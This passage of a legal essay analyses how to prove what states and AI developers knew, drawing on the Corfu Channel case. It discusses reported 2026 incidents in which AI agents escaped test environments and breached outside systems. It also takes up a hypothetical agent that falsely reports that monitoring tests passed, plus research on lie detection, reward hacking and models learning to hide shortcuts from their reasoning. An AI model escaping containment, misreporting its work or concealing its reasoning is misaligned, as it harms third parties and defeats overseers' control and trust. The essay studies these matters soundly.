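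It describes the alternative of looking only at the state's central decision-makers. Suppose soldiers kill 5,000 members of a religious group, intending to destroy the group, after the government and the high command have ordered them not to. On the Court's approach, the state has still committed genocide.

This objection is weaker when the issue is knowledge. A government's orders are good evidence of what the state is trying to do, so it seems odd to look for the state's intent in soldiers who disobeyed them. But ministers employ lookouts, inspectors and analysts to gather most of a state's information, so a rule that counted only what ministers knew would treat the state as ignorant of most of what happens in its territory.

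The law is more specific about complicity. The commentary on Article 16 requires awareness in "the relevant State organ or agency providing aid or assistance", and in 2007 the Court asked whether the organ or person giving the aid had "acted knowingly". Milanovic therefore concentrates on the officials who decide on the aid or provide it. These officials can usually be identified, at least in principle, because someone has to approve the licence or send the intelligence. When a state fails to warn, as Albania failed to warn the British ships, there is no such act to trace to an official, so a court must first decide whose job it was to give the warning.

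### A sentry who tells nobody

Suppose a sentry at the monastery saw the mines go into the water but told nobody, because he had left his post earlier that night and was afraid of being found out.

If any organ's knowledge counts, Albania knew. Milanovic partly supports this view. He points out that when an intelligence agent knows something that his superiors and the head of government do not, their ignorance is legally irrelevant because the law treats the state as a single entity. But he is writing about officials whose own conduct is in question. Without that limit, Albania would be responsible even if the only witness was an army cook who happened to look out of a window.

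If only the commander's knowledge counts, Albania did not know. That result is hard to defend, because Albania would escape responsibility through the failure of its own warning system. It is normally reasonable to infer that the sentry reported what he saw, but proof that he kept quiet would defeat that inference and lead to the same result.

It seems best to count officials whose job was either to act on the information or to pass it on. This includes the sentry but not the cook. The test fits the rules on conduct, because a sentry's failure to report is an omission by an organ of the state. Even then, Albania would be responsible only if a prompt report could have reached someone able to warn the ships in time.

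The 1949 judgment does not settle the point, because nobody proved which sentries were on duty or that any of them had kept a secret. The opinions in the 2007 case slightly suggest that an official's knowledge does not count unless it reaches superiors. Judge Bennouna argued that Yugoslav officers at the Bosnian Serb headquarters must have informed their superiors, which he would not have needed to argue if the officers' own knowledge had been enough. But those officers were working with another army, and reporting its plans to Belgrade may not have been part of their job.

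### An intelligence service that knows and a ministry that supplies

Suppose a state's intelligence service learns that the police in an allied country torture prisoners in restraint chairs. The first state's interior ministry is donating restraint chairs to those police, and nobody at the ministry has seen the intelligence.

If any organ's knowledge counts as the state's, the state knowingly helped the torturers. The state did not do so under the wording of the Article 16 commentary, because the organ that provided the chairs did not know about the torture. A court might infer that the ministry had received the intelligence if it normally received such reports, but not if the distribution list showed that this one had gone elsewhere.

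Milanovic discusses a similar example, in which the CIA and the State Department do not tell the Defense Department everything they know about a foreign partner. The Defense Department wrongly concludes that there is no substantial risk and shares intelligence with the partner. The United States as a whole has all the information needed to recognise the risk, but no American official has recognised it.

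One solution is to add together what the different departments knew, as some American courts do with companies. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a federal appeals court held that a company knows the sum of what its employees know about an operation, even if the employees handling one part do not know what those handling another are doing. English law has no such doctrine, and the House of Lords has instead looked for a person who was the company's "directing mind".

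Milanovic rejects adding up different officials' knowledge in complicity cases for two reasons. First, recognising a risk requires somebody to put the facts together and judge what they mean, so having them in different files is not enough. Second, if no official reached the conclusion, attributing it to the state amounts to saying that somebody should have. That would turn a requirement of actual knowledge into one of constructive knowledge, which he thinks belongs in duties to prevent harm.

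His argument is convincing when each department has only part of the information. It does not cover the restraint chairs if the intelligence service also knew about the donation, because one organ then had all the information, and the state's only defence is that it was the wrong organ. The commentary's wording supports that defence, but the defence would let a state help torturers even when its own intelligence service knew it was doing so.

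A court might avoid this result by asking who took part in the decision. *Workshop on Intelligence Sharing in Multinational Military Operations* (Horvath and Mackenzie-Gray Scott, 2018) reports a discussion among government practitioners, academics and others, in which one participant suggested that the act of assistance could help show whose state of mind mattered within the state. If the ministry must consult the intelligence service before donating equipment to foreign police, the service takes part in the decision, so its knowledge should count. But a government could then reduce its legal risk by consulting fewer people.

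Another participant said that knowledge requires more than "mere receipt" of information, because somebody has to assess it. On this view, the ministry would not have actual knowledge if the intelligence report lay unread in its files. The participants did not settle these questions. One said that no state had ever been held responsible for complicity.

A court does not have to name the official who knew. Milanovic gives the example of the European Court of Human Rights, which found that Russia had restricted the opposition leader Alexei Navalny's rights in order to suppress political pluralism. It did not say whether the president, the prosecutors or the judges had that purpose. But a court should still be satisfied that some official knew, and evidence from different departments can help to show this.

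The British Parliament's intelligence committee investigated the mistreatment of detainees between 2001 and 2010. It found 232 cases in which British personnel appeared to have kept supplying questions or intelligence to foreign services after they knew or suspected mistreatment, or in the committee's view should have suspected it. The CIA had given a high-level briefing in September 2001, and by January 2002 officers abroad were reporting individual cases to senior managers, while the press was also covering the subject. The committee found it hard to understand how those at the top had missed the pattern.

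This differs from adding up what separate people knew, because much of the information had reached the same senior managers and so was evidence of what they knew. The Polish evidence about the CIA flights can be read similarly. Air traffic controllers and border guards may each have seen only part of the operation, but somebody had to arrange the special procedure at the airport, and that person probably knew what it was for.

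### Offices arranged so that nobody sees the whole

A government could exploit a rule against combining what different officials know. Suppose one office approves the restraint chairs without being told who will receive them. A second office ships them in sealed crates, and a third collects reports of torture by foreign police. The offices' rules forbid them to exchange files, so no official knows that the chairs are going to torturers.

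None of the three justifications for the 1949 judgment would help the victims here. No organ, including the office that can refuse approval, knows enough to make the state responsible. A court also cannot infer that anyone passed the information on, because the rules prohibited it.

The American doctrine is designed for this problem, since the court in the Bank of New England case was concerned that companies divide knowledge into small parts. The ILC's work offers a possible analogy, because a state cannot escape responsibility merely by dividing itself into separate entities under its own law. But that principle attributes conduct that somebody carried out, while a court that adds up knowledge may attribute to the state a conclusion that nobody reached. Milanovic cites no international ruling that adds up knowledge in this way, so a claimant relying on this approach under Article 16 would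 probably be asking the court to develop the law.

The claimant would do better to investigate whoever designed the system. If a minister kept the offices apart because he suspected what their combined files would show, he was wilfully blind, and the claimant can rely on his state of mind alone. The separation alone proves little, because governments also restrict access to intelligence to protect their sources. The evidence would be much stronger if the minister had introduced the separation just after the first reports of torture, or had applied it only to reports about favoured customers. Under Milanovic's test, the claimant would also have to show that the combined files would have made the minister practically certain of the torture and of how the police would use the chairs.

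If a state's duty to prevent harm covers dangers it should have known about, the claimant would only have to show that a competent government would have let the offices compare their files and would then have seen the danger. The claimant would not have to prove the minister's motive.

Domestic courts can also make a government examine its information before it acts. In 2019, the Court of Appeal of England and Wales reviewed licences for arms exports to Saudi Arabia, which was fighting in Yemen. The British government had chosen not to decide whether Saudi Arabia had broken the laws of war in particular past incidents. The court held that this was irrational because the question of whether there was a pattern of violations "required to be faced". It did not have to find that the government knew of such a pattern. The government then reassessed the incidents and concluded in 2020 that any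 violations had been isolated, a conclusion Milanovic considers dubious.

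## Applying these standards to governments and AI developers

Governments have not yet agreed on an international list of AI red lines, so no court has had to decide whether a state or a company knowingly crossed one. The best-known proposal comes from the Global Call for AI Red Lines, a campaign managed by two civil society organisations. It defines red lines as specific prohibitions on AI uses or behaviours "deemed too dangerous to permit under any circumstances". Its launch statement, *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025), asked governments on 22 September 2025 to agree on such limits by the end of 2026.

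The campaign does not endorse a particular list, but it gives examples. Some would restrict how people use AI, such as by forbidding governments to let it decide on a nuclear launch. Others concern what AI systems can do. One would ban systems that can copy or significantly improve themselves without explicit human authorisation, and another would ban those that people could not immediately shut down after losing control of them.

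On 30 November 2026, a month before the campaign's deadline, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for a "Manchester Compact" on AI, which Britain hopes to conclude during its 2027 G20 presidency. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists four guardrails: people must be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers must be open about risks, independent experts must be able to check how developers manage those risks, and the public must be able to trust that AI is a force for good.

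None of the campaign's examples specifies what a violator must have known. Most seem to depend only on the result, but some would be hard to apply without deciding what knowledge is required. A developer may test a system in good faith and wrongly conclude that it cannot copy itself. It may also not discover that it cannot shut a system down until it tries. By contrast, the example about mass persuasion covers systems "used to manipulate large populations", which seems to require a purpose.

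The Manchester proposal would require developers to be "open about what they know and quick to report incidents". This duty to share knowledge doesn't determine what a company must have known to be at fault. On its own, it would reward companies for running fewer tests, because they would have less to disclose. Independent checks would reduce that advantage, especially if the experts doing them worked inside the companies, an option Burnham mentioned to MPs.

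### What a government can see of a data centre

A government can observe much less of what happens inside a private data centre than Albania's lookouts could observe in the Corfu Channel. Officials might find out how much electricity the building uses, but that figure could be much the same whether its computers were translating documents or breaking into a hospital's network. If a state's control of a guarded strait does not by itself prove that it knew what happened there, its control of the land under a data centre is even weaker evidence of knowledge.

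Suppose an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks with little supervision, runs in an American data centre and enters a Portuguese hospital's network. If nobody had warned American officials, Portugal would probably fail to prove that the United States actually knew of the danger. Portugal would have a better chance under a rule that covers what a state should have known, but it would still have to show that a competent government would have learned of the danger in the ordinary course of its work.

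What counts as ordinary depends partly on whether developers have to report incidents. According to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), only China and the European Union had adopted such a requirement for general-purpose AI by July 2025. California passed a reporting law later that year. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, published by act legal, explains that the EU's AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises them. Once the AI Office receives a report, it can no longer plead ignorance and can only argue that it did enough, much like Iran after the American embassy telephoned for help.

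The Commission has made clear that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. This is sensible, because a developer that expected its report to be used as evidence against it would have good reason to report late or vaguely. In the Nicaragua case, for example, the government's prompt closure of an airstrip became evidence that smugglers had used it.

Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has also been able to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents and evaluate a model directly, if necessary by requiring access to the source code. The Commission can restrict a model's sale in the EU and fine its provider up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The fines also apply to a provider that withholds information or refuses access, whereas the International Court of Justice can do little more than note a state's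 refusal. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the first requests for information went to providers of the most advanced models around the world and covered security, external evaluation and how providers monitor the use of their models.

If the test is what an authority would have learned by using its powers reasonably, one that can inspect a model and never does so is easier to blame than one that has no such power. A government could avoid that blame by never passing a law like the AI Act, which grants these powers, so a should-have-known rule for AI would need a minimum standard that every state had to meet, as Austria proposes for cyberattacks. A contact point and a reporting duty for developers would be a modest start.

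The AI Office's powers also separate knowledge from control of territory. The Office can inspect a model because its provider sells it in Europe, even if the model runs in Texas. Any duty to stop people using American territory to harm other countries falls on the United States, whose officials may have seen less of the model. Albania controlled the coast it watched, but with AI, the authority that knows most may have no power over the building where the model runs. Its knowledge does not become American knowledge unless it warns the United States.

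The AI Office still has incomplete information. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that a breach by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 was reportable under the Act, but that future incidents may not be. An unreleased research model carried out most of that breach, and the European reporting rules may not cover such a model, according to *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). Companies test their newest systems before releasing them, so the AI Office may know least about the systems most likely to surprise their developers.

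Governments know about the danger in general. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, wrote to Burnham on 29 November that AI capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them", though it said it was highly uncertain. Burnham read the passage to a parliamentary committee the next day, according to a transcript that the MP Liam Byrne (2026) published in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*. Britain could hardly claim ignorance of the risk afterwards, just as governments that approve the United Nations' climate summaries cannot claim ignorance of climate change. But the letter would not help to prove that British officials knew what a particular agent was doing in a particular data centre.

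### Developers hold the evidence

The law of state responsibility, including the ILC Articles, does not bind companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Nobody can sue them at the International Court of Justice, and their conduct is not attributed to the United States merely because they are American companies. They answer to national law, to European law when they sell in Europe, and to their customers and investors. The Corfu Channel case is relevant to them only as an example of how to prove what a party knew when that party controls most of the evidence.

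A developer holds the logs of what its agents did, the transcripts of their work and the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and it employs the people who were on duty. In one respect, it controls the evidence more tightly than Albania did, because Britain could send minesweepers into the channel, but an outsider cannot rerun an unreleased model without the developer's help.

A developer builds the test environment, sets the agent's task and can record almost everything the agent does, so its control is closer to a state's control over a prison than over a coastline. In El-Masri's case, the government had to explain what had happened in its custody. If a victim shows that an agent came from a developer's test, it seems fair to make the developer explain how the agent got out.

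It would be less fair to presume that the developer's staff knew about the escape at the time. A complete transcript proves that the company had the information on file, but doesn't prove that anybody had read it. Missing records can also have an innocent explanation, because an agent that breaks into its developer's systems might damage the records there. A gap in the logs is then weaker evidence against the company than a missing page in a sentry's logbook would be against a coastguard.

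Regulators and prosecutors can at least compel a company to produce documents. After the July breach, Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI, and other state attorneys general asked it to preserve its internal records (Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*). Independent investigators can also help. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, notes that METR, which evaluates AI models, published its own report on the incident with Redwood Research. That report quoted the models' reasoning at length, while OpenAI's quoted almost none, according to Mowshowitz.

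Companies can still limit what outsiders publish. Byrne told Burnham that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an evaluator's evidence about how the company uses AI to keep AI safe. As with Serbia's blacked-out minutes, the redacted material may be damaging or merely confidential. A regulator that can demand the full text should do so before drawing conclusions from the redactions.

### The agents that left their test environments

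In July 2026, OpenAI's agents left the environment where the company was testing their hacking skills and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an autonomous agent had attacked it. Five days later, OpenAI disclosed that its own models were responsible, as Arnold and Llerena (2026) recount in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. OpenAI also told the AI Office.

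On 23 July, Anthropic began reviewing the transcripts of its own cybersecurity tests, prompted by OpenAI's announcement, according to *5 Things To Know On Anthropic Claude Autonomous Hack* (Alspach, 2026). At the end of the month, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had entered the systems of three outside organisations. Sabin reports that Meta has described similar incidents.

OpenAI and Anthropic investigated and published what they found, whereas Albania kept quiet and held no inquiry. But disclosure in July is no better evidence that a company was ignorant in June than Albania's silence in November was that it had known in October, since a company may be open about an accident it foresaw. The disclosures are useful mainly for the facts they contain. OpenAI's technical report of 26 August gave outsiders the company's own account of what its monitoring had detected, while Britain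 never had an account from Albania of what its lookouts had seen.

According to that report, as Sabin describes it, an internal team noticed in late May that agents were reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, which responders traced to agents moving through the company's network in an unexpected way. The on-call staff decided the test did not need to stop. On 19 July, three days after Hugging Face's announcement, agents were breaking into OpenAI's internal systems.

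So people at OpenAI actually knew that agents had got out of their test environment, and this doesn't have to be inferred. They may not have known that the agents would enter another organisation's systems. In May and June that was still a prediction, and nothing in the published timeline suggests that staff thought it nearly certain. It also isn't clear whether the people who handled the June alert had heard about the May observations. If they hadn't, the company may have had all the information it needed without any employee having put it together.

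OpenAI may also have known the facts without understanding them, just as Albania's sentries might have seen unknown ships at night without realising that they were laying mines. In *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, OpenAI explains that it first saw the breach mainly as a security problem, and only later understood that its models had been resorting to unintended methods to solve hard tasks. A developer that sees a breach as a security problem will fix the security flaw, but may not investigate what its models have learned to do.

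The most important missing evidence is why the on-call staff let the test continue. They may have thought the alert was trivial, or seen the danger and accepted it. Mowshowitz complains that OpenAI's report contains essentially no employee reasoning, which is a serious omission if the question is what the company knew. OpenAI does concede in the report that, "with the benefit of hindsight", some early signals could have led to an earlier response. But the alert reached the staff on 27 June, so they didn't need hindsight to know about it, though they may have needed it to understand how much the alert mattered.

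For Anthropic, the published evidence suggests something closer to constructive knowledge. The company had the transcripts in its files but apparently did not know what they showed until it went back to read them. A critic could argue that anyone who tests a model's ability to hack should promptly check which systems it accessed. Anthropic could answer that it believed the tests were isolated from the internet, so it had no reason to look for outside victims. No developer could have relied on that answer after 21 July, because OpenAI's disclosure put the whole industry on notice.

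The Commission may eventually have to decide some of this. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report of 4 December that the Commission is preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open in December or slip to January. Officially, the Commission has only requested information, and a spokesperson said it was assessing the replies. Both companies had voluntarily handed over documents before those requests, but the AI Office considered the documents insufficient, according to Euronews reporting that Constantin cites.

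The Act may not apply, because it exempts research and both companies were testing their models. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment. On that theory, the Commission would need to prove only that OpenAI had assessed the risk badly, not that anybody there expected the breach. Bad risk assessment is far easier to show from the May and June warnings than actual knowledge is.

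### Five drafts of one red line

A government that wanted to prohibit such incidents could start with a rule that a developer must not let its AI agents enter other organisations' computer systems without permission. It would then have to decide what, if anything, the developer must have known to have broken it. The table gives five versions of the rule.

| A developer breaches the rule if its agent enters the system and… | What a regulator must prove | Whom the rule lets off |
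|---|---|---|
| 1. (nothing more is required) | Whose agent it was, and that it entered without permission | No developer whose agent did it, however careful |
| 2. the developer knew or should have known of a serious risk and did not take reasonable measures | What a competent developer would have noticed and done | Developers whose agents did something nobody could have foreseen |
| 3. the developer knew, in time to stop it, that the agent was doing this or almost certainly would; a court may infer this from circumstances | That somebody at the company actually knew | Careless developers, including those that never read their own logs |
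| 4. the developer knew, or suspected and deliberately did not check | Knowledge, or else a suspicion, a choice not to check, and what a check would have revealed | Developers that never suspected anything |
| 5. the developer intended it | That the company wanted the agent to enter or, on the wider view of intent, was practically certain it would | Almost every developer whose agent escaped by accident |

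The first draft fits the idea of a red line best, and it matches the general rule that a state can breach most obligations regardless of what it knew. By their own accounts, both companies would be in breach. Ignorance would be no defence, so a developer would gain nothing by not looking, though it would have more reason to hide what it found. Some problems of proof would remain. Hugging Face could report that an agent had attacked it, but until OpenAI came forward, somebody still had to establish whose agent it was. The main objection is that the rule treats a developer that took every known precaution the same as one that took none.

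The second draft answers this objection by examining the developer's precautions. OpenAI would have difficulty defending itself because it had received warnings and let the test continue. Its investigation also found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting weaknesses in their environment. If the company could have noticed this earlier, it had more reason to expect trouble. This draft is weaker where courts judge competence by what others in the industry do, as they tend to. If several leading companies had agents that escaped, each could cite the others to argue that a competent developer would have missed it too. A regulator could address this by setting its own minimum standard, such as requiring someone to review the transcripts of every hacking test within a few days.

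EU law already has a rule similar to the second draft. Under Article 101 of the AI Act, the Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model for breaking the rules "intentionally or negligently", so it does not need to prove what anyone at the company knew if it can show carelessness.

Under the third draft, the wording of the prohibition matters as much as the mental element. If the rule prohibits entering other people's systems, the May and June warnings are only circumstantial evidence, and probably not enough to show that anyone at OpenAI was nearly certain of a breach. If it prohibits letting an agent keep running after it has left its test environment, the May observation is direct evidence of knowledge. A red line that requires knowledge should therefore also prohibit the early, visible step, because a rule against only the eventual harm would apply only to developers that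 had already watched that harm happen.

The fourth draft extends the third to developers that avoid finding out. Under Milanovic's test, a regulator would also have to show what a check would have revealed. With states, this is often the hardest part to prove, because an attaché's unwritten warning cannot be recovered, whereas a developer's unread transcripts usually still exist. Nothing published so far suggests that OpenAI or Anthropic deliberately avoided finding out, and Anthropic's review was the opposite of wilful blindness. The draft would cover a competitor that read OpenAI's announcement, suspected that its own agents had done the same, and told its staff not to read the old transcripts.

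The fifth draft would clear both companies, since neither appears to have wanted its agents to attack anyone. OpenAI says its agents were trying to complete their tests. An intent requirement makes more sense for red lines on use, such as a government ordering an AI system to manipulate an election. It would achieve very little for red lines on behaviour, because developers rarely want their systems to escape. This draft covers the company's intent, and whether the agent itself intended anything is a separate problem.

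Companies and states do not have to be held to the same draft. The first draft would make a government responsible for every agent that a private company ran from its territory, which is close to the presumption that the Court rejected in 1949. A government has much less control over the agent than the developer does and usually learns of an incident later. The second draft is fairer to governments, and reporting duties and inspection powers would help determine what a government should have known.

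### "The objective, or the effect"

Article 5 of the AI Act, which lists the practices the EU bans outright, offers a way to avoid having to prove a company's state of mind. It prohibits AI systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques "with the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting people's behaviour, so that they make a decision they would not otherwise have made and somebody suffers, or is reasonably likely to suffer, significant harm. The ban on exploiting people who are vulnerable because of their age, disability or social or economic situation also applies to either objective or effect.

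The word "or" joins the first and fifth drafts. If a regulator finds a design document showing that a company set out to manipulate gamblers, it can rely on the objective. If the company designed its system only to keep people playing, and the system learned on its own to exploit addicts, the regulator can rely on the effect without deciding whether the managers knew. The preamble to the Act confirms that a company need not have intended the harm.

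This wording does not remove fault from the prohibition altogether. The techniques must be subliminal or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive", and lawyers can argue about whose purpose that means when a system has learned the technique in training. The preamble also makes an allowance for distortions that come from outside the system and that the company could not reasonably have foreseen. An effect can also be difficult to prove, because the regulator has to show what people would have decided without the manipulation.

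Applied to the agents, the rule would forbid a developer from running an agent with the objective, or the effect, of entering another organisation's systems without permission. Both companies would have breached it, and the on-call staff's reasoning would affect only the penalty. Under Article 99 of the Act, an authority setting a fine for a prohibited practice considers whether the breach was intentional or negligent and whether the company reported it. It seems better to distinguish careful developers from reckless ones when setting the penalty, because a company that wants a lower fine then has a reason to produce its own records.

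An effect-based rule works only after something has happened. That is tolerable for a breach of a company's servers, which the company can investigate and repair, but much less so for an AI system that helps somebody build a biological weapon, because the red line is meant to prevent that effect entirely. For such dangers, a rule would need to add a third alternative to the objective and the effect, namely a serious risk that a competent developer would have found by testing. The regulator would then have to prove what the company should have known, but could do so before anyone was harmed.

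## Inferring what an AI system knew when it misled its overseers

A red line could also prohibit AI systems from deceiving the people who supervise them. Enforcing it would require telling deception from error, which seems to depend on what the system knew. California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) already requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" involving frontier models, which are those trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, to the state's Office of Emergency Services. These incidents include a model using "deceptive techniques" against its developer "to subvert the controls or monitoring" the developer has put in place, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and demonstrates a materially increased risk of catastrophe.

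### A definition without a mental element

The definition does not mention knowledge, belief or intent. The legislature did account for a speaker's state of mind elsewhere in the Act. It banned developers from making materially false statements about catastrophic risk, but exempted statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. The definition has no such exception for models. *California’s SB 53*, a summary by the policy institute Future of Privacy Forum, describes the incident as a model "deliberately evading developer safeguards", but the word "deliberately" is not in the definition.

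A lawyer could still argue that the wording implies a mental element. "To subvert" may describe the model's purpose, as "rendered for" seemed to in the early draft on complicity, or only the result. "Deceptive" is ambiguous too. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) point out in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that a stick insect deceives predators by the shape of its body without trying to.

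In a hypothetical case, a developer has an AI agent update the software that monitors the developer's other agents. The update can go live only if it passes all 212 tests. Three tests fail because the new version misses some network traffic, but the agent reports that every test passed. The developer installs the update, which leaves a gap in the monitoring. The agent made a mistake if it overlooked three lines in a long log, but it deceived the developer if it registered the failures and reported the opposite. The false report and the gap are the same either way, so telling deception from a mistake requires evidence of what the agent knew, or some substitute for that evidence.

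Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind describe other explanations that are neither plain error nor strategic deception. The agent may have acquired a reflex in training, so that it ends such tasks with "all tests passed" whatever the log contains. It may be treating the task as fiction and playing a part, or its instructions may have changed what it believes, for example by describing the three tests as obsolete. Smith and colleagues compare the reflex to the whining of a dog at the door when it only wants to play in the garden. The dog may have learned that whining opens the door, though its owner thinks it needs the toilet. If it keeps whining when the owner is plainly sceptical, that suggests a reflex.

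### Rerunning the agent

In 1949, the International Court of Justice inferred Albania's knowledge from what its lookouts could see and from how Albania behaved. Both kinds of evidence have a counterpart for the AI agent.

For an AI agent, the equivalent of the view from the coast is whether the true fact was available to it. If its software cut off the log before the three failures, the agent could not have learned of them from the log. If the failures were in the text it processed, investigators can run the same model on the same inputs and ask how many tests failed. It might answer correctly in 980 of 1,000 runs, for example. This re-enactment is better than the one at Saranda because the developer's records contain the exact text the agent processed, while nobody at Saranda knew what the weather had been on the night of the minelaying.

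One of Krylov's objections to the experts' test still applies. The watchers on the hill knew a ship was coming, and asking a model directly about failures also tells it what to look for. A model that finds the failures when asked may have missed them when it wrote its report.

A better test keeps the task and the log the same and removes only the reason to lie, which here is the rule that the update goes live only if every test passes. Suppose the agent falsely reports success in 940 of 1,000 runs with that rule and in 30 of 1,000 without it. Carelessness can hardly explain the difference, because the log is equally long in both cases. If the agent makes honest mistakes equally often with and without the rule, they account for only about 30 of the 940 false reports. A reflex is harder to rule out, because training might have taught the agent to report success whenever a release depends on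 it.

Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) use a similar comparison in *Telling FIBS* as one of three grounds for saying that a model believes something. The others are that the text in front of the model clearly establishes the fact, and that the model could not have done well in training without accepting it. They look only for "knowing falsehoods", statements the model believes to be false, to avoid philosophical disputes about what counts as deception, which usually involves intent.

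For an AI agent, the evidence comparable to Albania's behaviour is whether it acts differently when it thinks somebody is watching. OpenAI has published the reasoning of a model that had been told not to write code and thought about using some anyway. The model considered whether anyone could find out, concluded that they would see the code run, and decided to obey. Investigators could tell the agent in half of the reruns that nobody will ever read the log, then compare its reports with those from the other half.

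Researchers can even change what a model believes. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) uses contrasting beliefs to test whether a model is pursuing reward. The paper cites an older agent that was rewarded in training for collecting a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of a game level. The agent learned to run to the right instead of looking for the coin, and nobody could have seen the difference while the coin stayed where it was. The Court had no comparable way to change what Albania believed and watch what it did.

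### Asking again without the pressure

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) makes this kind of comparison across 1,500 examples. Each example concerns a fact, such as the American poverty rate in 2020. One prompt puts the model in a situation that gives it a reason to misstate the fact. Other prompts ask about the fact neutrally three times, and for yes-or-no facts, two indirect questions check whether the answers are consistent. A second AI model identifies what each answer asserts, and a program compares the statement made under pressure with the neutral answers. If the neutral answers are inconsistent, the benchmark treats the model as having no belief about the fact and does not count the statement as a lie.

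The researchers tested 30 models, which developers have since replaced with much stronger ones. Grok 2 lied in 63 per cent of the examples and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 26.6 per cent. Models trained with more computing power answered more accurately when asked neutrally but were, if anything, less honest under pressure.

The benchmark is better at comparing models than at judging a single statement. When people labelled 150 examples, their verdicts matched 86.4 per cent of the automatic ones, so about one in seven differed. Ren and colleagues also asked GPT-4o whether it had told the truth, in a way meant to remove the pressure, and its answers agreed with the benchmark 83.6 per cent of the time. The researchers did not test for intent to mislead, which they built into the scenarios.

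Smith and colleagues doubt that models take these scenarios seriously. In one, the model plays a secret service agent who has to tell the president whether anyone has breached a store of classified documents. Gemini 2.5 Pro replied in the style of a novel, describing the agent's rigid posture and steady voice before assuring the president that everything was secure. The benchmark would count this as a lie, although the model may have been writing fiction. When the researchers asked Gemini who would write such prompts, it often guessed an AI safety researcher.

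They also found the opposite problem. After they told Gemini that it was Qwen, a rival model, it kept to that identity so firmly that they thought its belief had really changed. So a neutral answer may not reveal what a model believed under pressure. This is less of a problem for the agent with the failed tests, because updating software is ordinary work and nobody asked it to play a character, though it might still have thought the whole job was an evaluation.

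### Reading a model's internal activations

While a model processes text, its network computes large arrays of numbers called activations. A probe is a small program that researchers train to recognise patterns in those numbers, for example by showing it the activations behind many true and false statements. Nobody could examine an Albanian sentry in this way, but a probe's output is still circumstantial evidence, so investigators would still have to infer what the model knew. Recent studies disagree about how good that evidence is.

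For *Did you lie?* (2026), a paper from Britain's AI Security Institute, Cooney, Africa and Irving trained 13 models to behave in a hidden way and deny it. One assumed its user was female and chose feminine forms when translating into French. When the user asked, it said it had no information about their gender. The researchers confirmed the hidden beliefs by reading the models' written reasoning, then tried several lie detectors.

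The detectors based on activations or on answer probabilities had typical accuracies of 0.81 to 0.85 on models prompted to lie, but only 0.50 to 0.65 on models trained to lie. An accuracy of 0.5 is no better than guessing. An AI judge that read the models' written reasoning scored 0.82, partly because the researchers had chosen models whose reasoning revealed their beliefs. The researchers also found a calibration error in an influential earlier study. Correcting it reduced the share of lies that the study's probe detected from at least 96 per cent to 73.2 per cent, at a false alarm rate of 1 per cent.

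Four months later, Hollinsworth and colleagues, from the research organisation FAR.AI, reported much better results with more elaborate probes and 163,016 training transcripts. In one comparison, two models denied having the same hidden goal, but only one had it. With the reasoning removed, a reader could not have told the true denials from the false ones. The probe caught 94 per cent of the lies and wrongly flagged 3 per cent of the honest denials.

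The researchers tested eight models with hidden goals, seven of which came from the British study. They measured how often a probe gave a lie a higher score than an honest denial, so guessing would give 50 per cent. The results were above 90 per cent for five models and just over 80 for two that concealed an assumption about the user's gender. The lowest result, 63 per cent, was for a model trained to do badly at mathematics on purpose. The researchers argue that this model may not have believed it had such a goal, and the result rose to 93 per cent when the model's context included an example of the behaviour. Their explanation is plausible, but it shows how hard a probe is to check, because when the probe disagrees with the label, either could be wrong.

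Cooney and colleagues call this problem circularity. To test a lie detector, researchers need examples in which they already know what the model believes, and finding that out is itself a form of lie detection. They can therefore test a probe only on lies that some other method can already expose. This limit applies to Hollinsworth and colleagues' hidden-goal tests, for which they kept only the lies that a monitor could recognise in the models' reasoning. A probe's 94 per cent result may not apply to a model whose reasoning does not reveal its lies.

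### When training changes the written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. If the agent wrote that three tests had failed and that it would report success anyway, investigators would have something close to a confession. But training can remove such admissions without removing the behaviour.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, separate from any released model, that penalised shortcuts the model mentioned in its written reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results. Terms associated with cheating became 61 per cent less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of cheating in the model's solutions rose by 26 per cent. The share of shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. If the number of shortcuts grew in line with the signs of cheating, the number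 of unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled. In a comparable run without the penalty, mentions of cheating stayed about the same.

After such training, a model's failure to mention a shortcut in its reasoning is poor evidence either that it took none or that it was hiding one. The Court could treat Albania's silence about the minefield as suspicious because nobody had penalised Albania for speaking. A model that was penalised for mentioning shortcuts may have learned to leave them out without intending to hide them.

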